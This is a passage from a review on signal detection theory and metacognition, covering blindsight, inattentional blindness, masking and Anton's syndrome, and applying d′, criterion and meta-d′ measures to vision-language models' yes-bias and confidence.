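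Yes-or-no answers can't settle this, for the reason Witt and colleagues gave about biases in general. Michel and Lau accept that a complete lack of awareness may be difficult to establish, but they also ask what could count as evidence for blindsight if every criterion effect is non-perceptual by definition. Both sides agree that GY's denials greatly understate the information he can use. That result is more useful for research on VLMs, because we can study a VLM's internal evidence without deciding whether it has experiences.

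### Inattentional blindness

Healthy people also miss things in plain view. In one experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes failed to report a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Most researchers have taken such failures to mean that people don't see what they don't attend to. They usually infer this from the answer to a single question, asked afterwards, about whether the person noticed anything unusual.

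In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone, Phillips and colleagues (2025) followed that question with others about the object's location, colour or shape. They ran five preregistered experiments with more than 25,000 people, who each had only one critical trial because the object would no longer be unexpected on a second. In three experiments, the researchers showed some people no extra object but asked them the same questions, which gave a false-alarm rate. They then pooled everyone's answers and analysed them as if they came from one observer.

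| Experiment | Unexpected object | Denied noticing it | d′ for its features among those who denied it | c for noticing, all participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 28.6% | Side 0.51 | Not measured |
| 2 | Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 27.7% | Colour 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 3 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 30.9% | Side 0.34 (most confident group only) | Not measured |
| 4 | Black or white shape, 5 seconds | 57.3% | Colour 0.82, shape 0.21, side 0.07 (not significant) | 0.85 |
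| 5 | Orange or green shape, 5 seconds | 29% | Colour 0.12, shape 0.23, side 0.03 (not significant) | 0.45 |

In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared to one side. Of those who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 63.6% then chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The same score would result if 27% of them knew the side perfectly and the rest guessed, so it doesn't show that each of them had a faint impression of the line. In a much larger third experiment, Nartker and colleagues tested whether unsure people were responsible for the effect. Of the 1,634 people who denied noticing the line, 204 were highly confident. Even this group did better than chance, with a d′ equivalent to about 60% correct. That makes a simple split between hesitant and truly blind participants less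 likely, but a minority who knew the side could still have produced the result.

The fourth experiment shows how people can answer a forced question without perceiving the answer. Participants counted how often either black or white squares bounced off the edges of a display. They missed 86.6% of the unexpected shapes in the colour they were ignoring, but only 28.7% of those in the colour they were following. Someone who was following black squares and noticed nothing could reason that the shape had probably been white. The fifth experiment ruled out this strategy by having everyone follow white squares and making the shapes orange or green. The d′ for colour fell from 0.82 to 0.12. An unbiased person with a d′ of 0.12 would name the right colour about 52% of the time. The remaining effect is real but so small that Nartker and colleagues needed 2,339 people who denied noticing the shape to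 detect the effect.

The bias in the original question is larger and easier to establish. In the fifth experiment, 71% of people shown a shape said they had noticed something, as did 7.2% of people shown nothing. This gives a d′ of 2.01 and a c of 0.45. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, 84% of those shown a shape would have reported it if they had used an unbiased criterion. The share of apparently blind participants would then have fallen from 29% to 16%, and in the fourth experiment from 57% to about 25%.

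Participants had reasons to be cautious about saying yes. Nartker and colleagues suggest that some may have doubted whether what they saw counted as unusual, or feared having to identify it. Others may have worried that saying yes would suggest they had neglected the counting task. But even with an unbiased criterion, many people would still deny seeing an object that was on the screen for five seconds. Inattention evidently reduces what people can report, though by less than answers to the traditional question suggest.

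The people who said no may have been weakly aware of the object, but Nartker and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with this. Unconscious perception could also explain the correct guesses.

### Pictures hidden by masks

A third group of experiments makes a picture hard to see by showing it very briefly between other patterns, called masks. If people could identify a masked picture but couldn't tell that they were doing better than guessing, that would be good evidence of perception without awareness. Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, looked for such cases without asking people whether anything was visible.

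Nine people each completed 2,600 trials. Each trial had two intervals of masks, and in one interval a striped patch, tilted left or right, appeared between the masks. The participants had to name a tilt for both intervals, although one had no patch, and bet on the answer they trusted more. They earned points for correct answers and for betting on correct answers. Three of them later repeated the experiment with feedback, this time knowing that one interval had no patch.

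Peters and Lau found no sign that people identified the tilt without awareness. As soon as people could name the tilt better than chance, they also bet on the interval with the patch more often than chance. An answer about the empty interval is a pure guess. If people identified the tilt without any awareness, a correct identification would feel no different to them from that guess, and their bets would split evenly between the two intervals even when they named the tilt correctly more than half the time.

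When people named the tilt correctly 75% of the time, they bet on the right interval only 68.6% of the time. Peters and Lau built a mathematical model of an observer who makes the best possible use of its evidence, and it showed the same difference, so the difference need not reflect a partial lack of awareness. The observer needs to interpret only the interval with the patch to name the tilt, but it has to compare both intervals to place a bet, so noise in the empty one can also mislead it.

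The experiment gives stronger evidence against a large gap between performance and awareness than against a small one. Peters and Lau added noise to the model's bets to imitate people with poorer access to their own perception, and the model then fitted the results less well. But the smallest amount of noise reduced the average share of variance explained only from 0.565 to 0.563. In three of the twelve sets of results, a model with some added noise fitted slightly better.

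One could also object that people might bet on a hunch without any visual experience. Peters and Lau count a hunch as awareness if it follows perception reliably. They still addressed the objection with a control experiment in which people chose the interval where the patch looked more visible, and the results were much the same. The review *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* lists other studies in which people's reports agreed with their performance. Some of them also used masks, and one tested patients with brain damage who didn't have blindsight.

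Peters and Lau also surveyed other researchers. Of those who answered, 94% believed in subliminal perception, but 64% thought nobody had convincingly shown that people can identify things below their threshold for awareness. Phillips (2021) argues in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* that researchers should assume perception is conscious until they have evidence otherwise. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* warns that many procedures apply such strict criteria for classifying perception as unconscious that they could miss real cases.

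The masking results don't settle the dispute about GY, because they concern direct identification by healthy people. Peters and Lau say they can't rule out indirect effects, such as a hidden picture speeding up a later response. Lau's two positions are also compatible, since a patient in whom awareness and performance separate is more interesting if the two go together in ordinary vision.

### Seeing nothing and describing it

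In Anton's syndrome, people who have lost their sight through brain damage insist that they can see. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man with a new haemorrhage toward the back of the right side of his brain and older damage on the left. His pupils still reacted to light, but he could recognise objects only by touch. After surgery he said that he could see, but he didn't blink at a threatening movement toward either side, and he wrongly described objects that doctors showed him. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who made up descriptions of her surroundings, although she walked into objects.

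Nobody knows why these patients deny their blindness. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* favours the theory that the cause is often damage to the connections between brain areas as well as to the visual cortex. A very lax criterion might explain why a patient says yes when asked whether something is there, but it doesn't explain where the details of an invented scene come from. They must come from memory, expectation or other senses, much as a VLM can describe an image that nobody supplied by drawing on its language prior. A doctor can detect the error only by changing what is in front of the patient and checking whether the description changes with it.

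## Measuring whether confidence follows perceptual evidence

The people in Peters and Lau's masking experiment bet on the answer they trusted more. Such bets test whether observers can tell which of their own answers are right, and confidence ratings test this without money. Psychologists call the original judgement, such as whether an image contains a lamp, the type 1 task, and the judgement of whether that answer was right the type 2 task.

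### Sensitivity, bias and calibration

Suppose three new observers each judge the 200 lamp images and do as well as the balanced observer did, with 152 right answers, 48 wrong ones and a d′ of about 1.4. After each answer, they say they are either 90% or 60% sure.

| Observer | Right, 90% sure | Right, 60% sure | Wrong, 90% sure | Wrong, 60% sure | Accuracy when 90% sure | Accuracy when 60% sure |
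|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 92 | 60 | 13 | 35 | 88% | 63% |
| Bold | 131 | 21 | 31 | 17 | 81% | 55% |
| Haphazard | 80 | 72 | 25 | 23 | 76% | 76% |

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well an observer's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The discerning observer reports 90% confidence on 61% of their right answers and only 27% of their wrong ones. The haphazard observer does so on 53% of their right answers and 52% of their wrong ones, so their ratings carry almost no information about whether an answer is right.

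Confidence bias is the overall tendency to report high confidence. The bold observer claims to be 90% sure 162 times, compared with 105 times for each of the others. In this example, the bold and discerning observers have equally good evidence, but the bold one needs less of it before claiming to be 90% sure.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the share of answers that are right. The discerning observer is well calibrated. The bold observer is overconfident, with an average confidence of 84% and an accuracy of 76%. The haphazard observer's average confidence equals their accuracy, which shows that comparing averages can reveal very little.

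Confidence ratings can separate right answers from wrong ones and still be poorly calibrated. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine someone who is 90% sure of every right answer, 80% sure of every wrong one, and right 60% of the time. This person's ratings identify every error, but 80% is far too high a probability for answers that are always wrong.

The Brier score combines these properties in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower scores are better. The discerning observer scores 0.168, the bold one 0.180 and the haphazard one 0.204. The haphazard observer would do better by saying "76%" every time, which would score 0.182. The score also depends on how many answers are right, so it is a poor way to compare confidence across tasks of different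 difficulty.

### Why confidence looks better on easy tasks

By analogy with signal detection, a type 2 hit is a right answer given with high confidence, and a type 2 false alarm is a wrong answer given with high confidence. The usual formula for d′ doesn't work for the rates of these hits and false alarms, because it assumes that the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. The type 1 criterion splits each of the original normal distributions into a part that produces right answers and a part that produces wrong ones, and these parts are not normal. The formula therefore gives 0.88 for the discerning observer and 0.71 for the bold one, although their evidence is equally good.

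The type 2 ROC curve avoids this assumption. It is an ROC curve built from the type 2 rates at each cutoff between low and high confidence. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

Even so, the area rises with performance on the type 1 task. An observer with a d′ of 0 is right only by luck and has no evidence that distinguishes right guesses from wrong ones. As d′ grows, right answers increasingly come from evidence far from the criterion, while most errors come from evidence just on the wrong side of it. For an unbiased observer who uses the evidence optimally, the area is 0.66 at a d′ of 1, 0.80 at 2 and 0.90 at 3. Making the lamps brighter would therefore seem to improve the observer's self-knowledge. A researcher who compared two VLMs by this area could mistake better vision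 for better insight into errors.

### From d′ to meta-d′

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a measure that takes performance into account. The measure, meta-d′, is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the real observer's confidence ratings.

The ideal observer says yes when the evidence x, measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, exceeds c, and reports high confidence in a yes when x also exceeds a second, higher criterion c₂. For yes answers, the type 2 hit and false-alarm rates are then

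H₂ = [1 − Φ(c₂ − d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c − d′/2)]

F₂ = [1 − Φ(c₂ + d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c + d′/2)]

The numerator of H₂ is the chance that an image with a lamp leads to a confident "yes", and the denominator is the chance that it leads to any "yes". F₂ is the same ratio for images without a lamp. Answers of "no" have matching formulas and their own confidence criterion, on the other side of c.

Once d′ and c are fixed, the ideal observer can change only c₂. Varying c₂ traces out a type 2 ROC curve, and each d′ gives a different curve. Meta-d′ is the d′ whose curve passes through the observed pair of rates.

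Suppose a fourth observer also gets 152 answers right, and reports high confidence in 91 of them and in 21 of the 48 wrong ones, with the same pattern for yes and no answers. Its confidence then has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.44. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1.4 and the same hit rate would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.27, so this observer's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well than the ideal observer's would. Its rates fit the curve for a d′ of 0.7, so its meta-d′ is 0.7. An ideal observer with that d′ would get only 64% of the answers right, but this doesn't affect the fit, which depends only on how confidence is distributed within the right answers and within the wrong ones.

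With more than two confidence levels, usually no curve passes through every point. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) describes how to search for the value that makes the observed ratings most probable. The method holds c/d′ at the observer's actual value, so that the ideal observer has a comparable bias toward yes or no. It fits the curves for yes and no together but keeps their data separate, because an observer may demand more evidence for a confident yes than for a confident no. In one example, shifting the two confidence criteria unevenly lowers the overall type 2 hit rate from 0.59 to 0.54 while the false-alarm rate stays at 0.14, although the evidence is no worse.

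Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives metacognitive efficiency, often called the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

At a ratio of 1, confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as the evidence for the decision allows. The fourth observer has a ratio of 0.5. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence is lost between the decision and the rating. A ratio above 1 suggests that the rating draws on information that the decision didn't use, such as evidence that arrived after the answer.

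The measure alone does not establish these interpretations. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer with a d′ of 2 whose confidence was based on a copy of the evidence with added noise of one standard deviation. This reduced meta-d′ to 1.07. However, they call the measure "descriptive but not explanatory", because other mechanisms, such as a confidence criterion that varies from trial to trial, could lower it by the same amount.

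Researchers can also calculate meta-d′ separately for yes and no answers, for example to test whether an observer can tell a correct "nothing there" from a miss. However, Maniscalco and Lau showed that poorer insight into one kind of answer can produce much the same data as perceptual evidence that varies more for one kind of stimulus than for the other. A difference between the two meta-d′ values might therefore come from perception rather than self-knowledge.

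### How well the measures perform

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures using six large sets of human data from two-choice perceptual tasks. To test validity, Rahnev lowered the confidence on a few right answers by one point and raised it on a few wrong ones. This should lower any valid measure, and it lowered all 17. In one dataset, altering 2% of the trials lowered meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98, and altering 6% lowered it to 0.72. The test shows only that the measures respond to the link between confidence and accuracy, not what produces that link.

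Sixteen of the measures had similar precision, judged by the size of the drop relative to each measure's normal fluctuations. The exception was meta-uncertainty, an estimate of how unsure people are about the reliability of their own evidence, which was much noisier.

The measures differed most in their dependence on task performance. From the hardest to the easiest stimuli, the area under the type 2 ROC curve rose by 2.3 standard deviations on average, and meta-d′ by 2.5. The M-ratio fell by only 0.18. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′, another common way to adjust for performance, overcorrected, and the resulting score fell by 0.58.

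Confidence bias also affected the scores. When Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people appear more confident, the type 2 area rose by 0.51 standard deviations, meta-d′ by 0.44 and the M-ratio by 0.27. Fleming and Lau had recommended the type 2 area and meta-d′ partly because, in theory, this bias doesn't affect them, so the theory holds only approximately for real ratings. A bias toward one of the two type 1 answers seemed to have little effect, but only ten people were tested for that result.

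The scores were also unstable from day to day. Even with 400 trials per day, the M-ratio had a test-retest reliability of 0.42, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Scores from odd and even trials in the same session agreed far better, so the instability isn't simply due to having too few trials. Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default, because no other measure was clearly better, but advises using it alongside others. He also suggests at least 100 trials per person, a single level of difficulty and a d′ above 1, since dividing by a small d′ makes the ratio erratic.

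Rahnev excluded people who were right less than 60% or more than 95% of the time, or who gave the same answer or the same confidence rating on more than 85% of trials. A VLM that always reports 95% confidence would fail the confidence-rating criterion, and its M-ratio would mean very little.

### Confidence as a probability

Meta-d′ leaves open how an observer should arrive at a rating. Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs, in *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*, define confidence as the probability that the choice is right, given the observer's internal evidence:

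confidence = P(correct | evidence, choice)

For the balanced observer, whose criterion is at the midpoint, this is 1/(1 + exp(−d′|x|)). With a d′ of 1.4, evidence 0.8 units from the midpoint justifies 75% confidence, and evidence 1.5 units away justifies 89%. Confidence defined this way is perfectly calibrated, meaning that 75% of the choices made with 75% confidence are right.

The definition has a surprising implication: as the stimulus gets stronger, confidence should rise on right answers and fall on wrong ones. Suppose an observer has to say whether a lamp is red or green. Positive evidence favours red, negative evidence favours green, and the evidence includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. The lamp is red, except at a stimulus strength of 0, where it is exactly halfway between the colours and we count "red" as right.

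| Strength of the red | Right answers | Average distance from the boundary when right | Average distance from the boundary when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

The observer answers "green" to a strongly red lamp only when noise pushes the evidence more than two units in the wrong direction. Noise that large is rare, and much larger noise is rarer still, so when this error occurs, the evidence is usually only just past the boundary and the observer has little confidence in the answer. When the lamp is weakly red, ordinary noise can push the evidence well into the green side and produce a confident error.

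Hangya and colleagues prove this for many kinds of noise, but they assume that the observer converts evidence into confidence in the same way at every level of difficulty. Experimenters therefore have to mix easy and hard trials at random, because an observer who saw all the hard trials together could learn that they were hard and lower their confidence.

When a stimulus favours neither answer, accuracy is 50%, but average confidence should be exactly 75% if the noise is symmetric and all stimulus strengths are equally common. Confidence is higher than accuracy because the observer can't know that the stimulus was uninformative and sometimes gets a strong impression from noise alone. Sorting trials by difficulty can therefore make a perfectly calibrated observer look miscalibrated.

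In *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence*, Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs tested the predictions with five people who heard clicks in both ears and judged which side was faster. Over 22,427 trials, as the difference in click rate grew, confidence rose on correct answers and fell on wrong ones. When the rates were equal, confidence averaged about 3 on a five-point scale. People responded faster when they were more confident, but response times on errors followed no consistent pattern, so the listeners can't have based their ratings on response time alone. Another 27 people showed the same confidence patterns when they judged which of two countries had more people.

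The match is weaker evidence than it seems for Sanders and colleagues' conclusion that the feeling of confidence comes from a calculation of probability. Any rating that grows with distance from the boundary will rise and fall in the same way, as the table shows, and the p-values of ordinary statistical tests did too in simulations by Hangya and colleagues. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* also objects that the experiment could not determine whether people's confidence is Bayesian, meaning a probability calculated from the evidence.

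### What the rating may be based on

If confidence ratings track accuracy, they must draw on some signal about accuracy, but that signal need not be the evidence behind the answer. Imagine an observer who judges 100 clear images with a d′ of 3 and 100 foggy ones with a d′ of 0.5, and gives high confidence to every clear image and low confidence to every foggy one. The observer gets about 93 of the clear images and 60 of the foggy ones right. Pooling all 200 gives a d′ of 1.4, a meta-d′ of about 2.0 and an M-ratio of 1.4, so the observer seems to have better than ideal insight. Yet every image within a set gets the same rating, so the ratings can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either set.

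This is why Rahnev warns against mixing levels of difficulty and against taking a ratio above 1 as proof of extra information. A researcher can detect the strategy of rating only image clarity by analysing the clear and foggy images separately, or by looking at the errors. Someone using this strategy will be more confident on clear images even when wrong, whereas a single noisy evidence variable predicts that confidence in errors falls as images become clearer. The absence of this fall is less secure evidence that an observer rates only clarity, because an observer who uses both the evidence and its clarity may also fail to show it.

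Confidence can also follow evidence that isn't perceptual. The people who compared populations saw only two names, and their ratings still fit the theory's predictions. A VLM that recognises a banana and relies on its language prior for the colour could be rightly confident about most bananas without using the colour in the picture. Expectations affect people's ratings as well. *Building worlds of your own* describes a detection task in which confidence shifted with the stated probability that a target would appear. That shift can be rational, but it means a change in confidence need not reflect a change in what the person perceived.

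Poor metacognitive sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Fleming and Lau point out that someone who vividly hallucinates a target will be confident and wrong, although the rating faithfully reflects the experience. Conversely, a patient with blindsight may have reliable hunches without any visual experience. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to judge natural images and rate their confidence, and reproduced several known cases in which confidence and accuracy diverge. They attribute these cases to adaptation to the statistics of ordinary images, so a mismatch in the laboratory doesn't necessarily mean the observer lacks access to the evidence.

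Finally, an observer could judge an answer by looking again. Suppose someone with a d′ of 1.4 forgets their first impression, takes a second look with fresh noise, and reports high confidence whenever the two answers agree. Their meta-d′ would be about 2.3 and their M-ratio about 1.6, even though they had no access to the evidence behind the first answer. A VLM can do something similar, since the image usually remains in its input when the user asks how sure it is. The visual tokens are the same, so the second look would not be independent, but the model could still read them differently.

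## Tests that change the question and keep the image

An experimenter can show a VLM the same picture any number of times, because the model keeps no memory of earlier trials. If the answer reliably changes when only the question changes, the picture can't have caused the change. Researchers have varied the response format, the wording and the stated base rate, and some have calculated d′ and c for models with the formulas psychologists use for people.

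### Real photographs and AI portraits

In *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 VLMs whether portraits were real or AI-generated, and compared their answers with those of 1,667 adults from an earlier study. The 198 portraits were 66 real photographs and two AI versions of each. The models saw four labelled examples and then judged one portrait at a time. "AI" counts as the signal, so calling a real photograph "AI" is a false alarm.

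Claude Opus 4.8 had a hit rate of 96.2%, but it also called 68.2% of the real photographs AI. Since z(0.962) is 1.77 and z(0.682) is 0.47,

d′ = 1.77 − 0.47 = 1.30

c = −(1.77 + 0.47)/2 = −1.12

Kim and colleagues add half a trial to each count, which changes the sensitivity to 1.27 and the criterion to −1.10. Opus was right 64.0% of the time when real and AI portraits were weighted equally. With the same sensitivity and an unbiased criterion, it would have been right about 74% of the time.

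| Model | AI portraits called AI | Real photographs called AI | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 1.27 | −1.10 | 64.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 1.11 | 1.45 | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 3.13 | 0.44 | 92.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% | 3.41 | −0.97 | 88.6% |

Opus and Llama 4 Maverick have similar sensitivity, but their criteria are the most extreme of the 19 models, in opposite directions. On a test with only AI portraits, Opus would have scored 96% and Llama 4 Maverick 18%.

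Adults in their 20s had an average d′ of 2.33. The best models from June 2026 matched them, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, both tested in July, did clearly better. Fable correctly flagged every AI portrait, but it had so many false alarms that its accuracy was no better than the young adults' 88.5%. An unbiased observer with Fable's d′ would score about 96%.

The d′ values for people and models aren't perfectly comparable. Each person judged only 10 real and 10 AI portraits, so after the correction even a perfect score gives a d′ of 3.38, while a model could reach about 5.1. Pooling the answers of everyone in their 20s avoids this ceiling and gives a d′ of 2.41, so the ceiling doesn't explain the gap. Sol also had the higher accuracy.

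A more serious concern is that the models may have been trained on the portraits. The real photographs come from a public dataset, and the AI versions have been online since August 2025. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that exposure to the photographs could inflate the models' scores. This would weaken their main conclusion, that models have overtaken people, rather than strengthen it as the researchers claim.

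They also contrast the models' biases with those of people, whose c was close to 0 at every age. But each human value is an average over an age group, while each model's value describes a single observer. A group would also average about 0 if half its members leaned toward "AI" and half toward "real". The data therefore show that people have no shared bias, but individuals could still be biased.

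Kim and colleagues then repeated the test five times with different labelled examples. Over all six runs, the models changed their answer at least once for 25.7% of the portraits. When the researchers reran four models with an identical prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5% of its answers and GPT-5.5 changed 9.1%. With new examples, they changed 6.8% and 11.4%. The examples clearly affected Sonnet, but most of GPT-5.5's changes would probably have occurred anyway. A researcher who tests a new wording also needs to rerun the original prompt before attributing a different answer to the wording.

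### Is this the same animal?

Bio-VQA, a set of questions about photographs of living things, includes a harder test of sensitivity. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 open-weight VLMs whether two photographs, placed side by side, showed the same individual animal. The animals were whale sharks, belugas, hyenas, leopards and zebras, and half of the pairs showed the same individual.

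The researchers used the image encoder DINOv2 to measure how alike the photographs looked. In the easy pairs, photographs of the same animal looked alike and photographs of different animals did not. In the hard pairs, photographs of different animals looked alike and photographs of the same animal did not. The researchers chose the random pairs without regard to appearance.

On random pairs, the average d′ was only 0.40 and the best was 0.70. Seventeen of the 18 models leaned toward "yes". LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna always answered yes, so its d′ was 0 for every type of pair. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a more sensitive model. The last two columns follow from its d′ and c.

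| Pairs | d′ | c | "Yes" to the same animal | "Yes" to different animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.29 | −0.88 | 98% | 40% |
| Random | 0.66 | −1.32 | 95% | 84% |
| Hard | −0.76 | −1.53 | 87% | 97% |

A negative d′ means that the model answered yes more often for pairs of different animals than for pairs showing the same one. Seventeen models had a negative d′ on the hard pairs. A response bias can't cause this, because it raises or lowers the yes rate for both kinds of pair. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that the models answer yes whenever two animals look alike. A model that does this will do well on easy pairs and worse than chance on hard ones. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the models recognised the animals and gave the opposite answer.

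Their best evidence is that MegaDescriptor, a specialist system that only compares image similarity, had a d′ of −0.97 on the hard zebra pairs. MegaDescriptor has no language model, so it has no separate stage at which it could misreport a match. They also point out that d′ was about as far below zero on hard pairs as it was above zero on random ones. This is weaker evidence because it holds well for only some of the models, and the size of the reversal depends on how the researchers chose the pairs.

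The same explanation casts doubt on Rayeed and colleagues' conclusion that most models failed to become more cautious as the pairs got harder. Their evidence is that c became more negative for these models. But c depends on where the criterion lies relative to the evidence, and the photographs changed between conditions. A model with a fixed rule of saying yes to similar-looking animals could therefore produce many more false alarms on the hard pairs.

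The low scores on random pairs don't show whether the models missed the animals' markings or failed to use them. MegaDescriptor reached only 0.73 on random zebra pairs, and there is no human score for comparison, so the photographs may contain little usable evidence.

### Yes or no, or a choice between two objects

If a model says yes to nearly every question, an experimenter can ask it to choose between alternatives instead. The LessWrong post *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model* did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older and fairly small VLM. The post is one person's work and covers only that model, with 39 images from 13 categories.

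The researcher asked about an object that was absent from each picture, such as a lamp in a photograph of a dog. LLaVA said yes all 39 times, and again all 39 times when the object was present, so its yes-or-no answers carried no information about whether the object was there. When the researcher asked instead whether the picture contained a lamp or a dog, it chose correctly 38 times out of 39, and 37 times when the order of the words was swapped. The post also counts two answers of "Dalmatian" instead of "dog" as correct, which raises the total from 75 to 77 out of 78. The 78 answers are not independent, because they come from two questions about each of 39 images, but the difference between the formats is far too large to be chance.

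LLaVA, however, chose between two words for one image, not between two images as in the forced choice of psychophysics. It could have answered "dog" because it detected the dog, without any evidence about whether there was also a lamp. The experiment therefore shows that the model can use evidence that an object is present, but doesn't show that it can detect an object's absence. A closer match would use one photograph of a dog with a lamp and another of a dog without one, and ask which contains the lamp.

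The post attributes the false answers to a bias toward yes that outweighs the visual evidence, which may be only part of the explanation. The researcher also measured how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no" before it answered, and found almost the same preference for present and absent objects. Such a bias alone would make the model say yes in both cases, but the preference would still be stronger when the object was present. The model seems to have made poor use of the visual evidence when asked a yes-or-no question.

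Rayeed and colleagues found an even larger effect of format on accuracy. Models scored an average of 3.9% when asked for an organism's common name. On the same photographs, they averaged 64.5% when given four names to choose from, against 25% for guessing. Rayeed and colleagues conclude that the knowledge was present but that the models couldn't retrieve the name unprompted.

Choosing a species from a list can require less visual evidence than naming it without one. The wrong options came from the same broad class as the right answer, such as birds or insects, but a model that recognised a duck without knowing its species could still reject a hawk, a finch and an owl. Its correct choice would show that it had enough evidence to exclude those three names, not that it could identify the species.

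### A contrast threshold that depends on the criterion

Psychologists measure how well people see faint patterns by finding the lowest contrast they can detect. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adapted this method to VLMs. They made grey images with random patterns of different coarseness, at 160 contrast levels from 0 to 0.8, and asked the models questions such as "Is there a pattern on the image?"

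For each level of coarseness, they fitted a curve to the share of yes answers:

P(yes) = 1 − exp(−(x/α)^β)

Here x is the contrast, and α and β set the position and steepness of the curve. The threshold is the contrast at which the curve reaches 50%, and contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by that threshold.

A threshold defined this way depends on both the model's sensitivity and its criterion for saying yes. For example, suppose a model's d′ is 20 times the contrast, so a contrast of 0.05 gives a d′ of 1. If the model says yes when the evidence is more than 1 standard deviation above the mean for a blank image, it will say yes half the time at a contrast of 0.05, so its threshold is 0.05 and its contrast sensitivity is 20. If a more cautious instruction raises the criterion to 2 standard deviations, the threshold rises to 0.10 and the contrast sensitivity falls to 10, even though the model's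 d′ at each contrast is unchanged.

The false-alarm rate would reveal the difference, since it falls from 16% to 2.3%. But the fitted curve always passes through zero when x is 0, which assumes that the model never reports a pattern in a blank image. The test included images with zero contrast, so the researchers could have compared the yes rate at each contrast with the rate for blanks. Even then, blank grey images are all identical, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same input would have a false-alarm rate of either 0% or 100%. Adding random noise to every image, with or without a pattern, would give a more useful estimate.

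A forced-choice version would ask which of two images has the pattern. Accuracy would start at 50% instead of 0%. The threshold could be the contrast at which accuracy reaches 76%, which corresponds to a d′ of 1. In the example, this contrast is 0.05 under either instruction. The model could also fail because it has difficulty comparing the two images.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also tested two models that only match images with captions, by having them choose between descriptions such as "a flat image" and "an image with a pattern". This task resembles a forced choice but uses only one image at a time, so a preference for one caption can shift the result just as a preference for "yes" can.

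The shape of a model's sensitivity curve is safer to interpret than its height. In the example, the stricter criterion halves the contrast sensitivity for every pattern, so the model still appears most sensitive to the same patterns. For two InternVL3 models, the patterns with the highest measured sensitivity were the ones whose removal most reduced accuracy in recognising ordinary objects. This is good evidence that the method measures something about vision, at least in those models.

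The estimates also varied across 25 wordings of the question, which replaced "pattern" with words such as "motif", "design" and "noise". Some of these words mean different things, so a change in the answer isn't always an error. The InternVL2.5 models were especially inconsistent, and LLaVA-1.5-7B was among the more consistent. A model that always says yes would be perfectly consistent, so consistency isn't necessarily a good sign.

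### Illusions that no longer deceive

VI-Probe, from *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), changes both the question and the image. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. VLMs often answer correctly that the two are equal, perhaps because they recognise a famous picture. VI-Probe edits 27 such illusions so that the correct answer changes, for example by making the two circles differ in size. As a control, it also removes the misleading surroundings from both the original and edited versions.

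One test asks two questions about each image, whether the two things are the same and whether they are different, to separate two kinds of bias. A model that favours the word "no" will answer no to both, whereas a model that favours the judgement "same" will answer yes to the first and no to the second. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same word to both questions 46.8% of the time. GPT-5 did so 7.7% of the time, but in another 31.1% of pairs its two answers agreed with each other and were wrong, which a preference for one word can't explain.

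Sun and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the model answered both questions about it correctly. GPT-5 was right on 91.7% of the original illusions and 4.5% of the edited ones. Without the misleading surroundings, its scores were 96.6% and 52.2%, so it could detect many of the same changes in a plainer picture. Its accuracy on edited illusions stayed between 0% and 5% as the edits grew larger, even when people nearly always noticed the change. These results support the researchers' view that GPT-5 recalled the standard answer.

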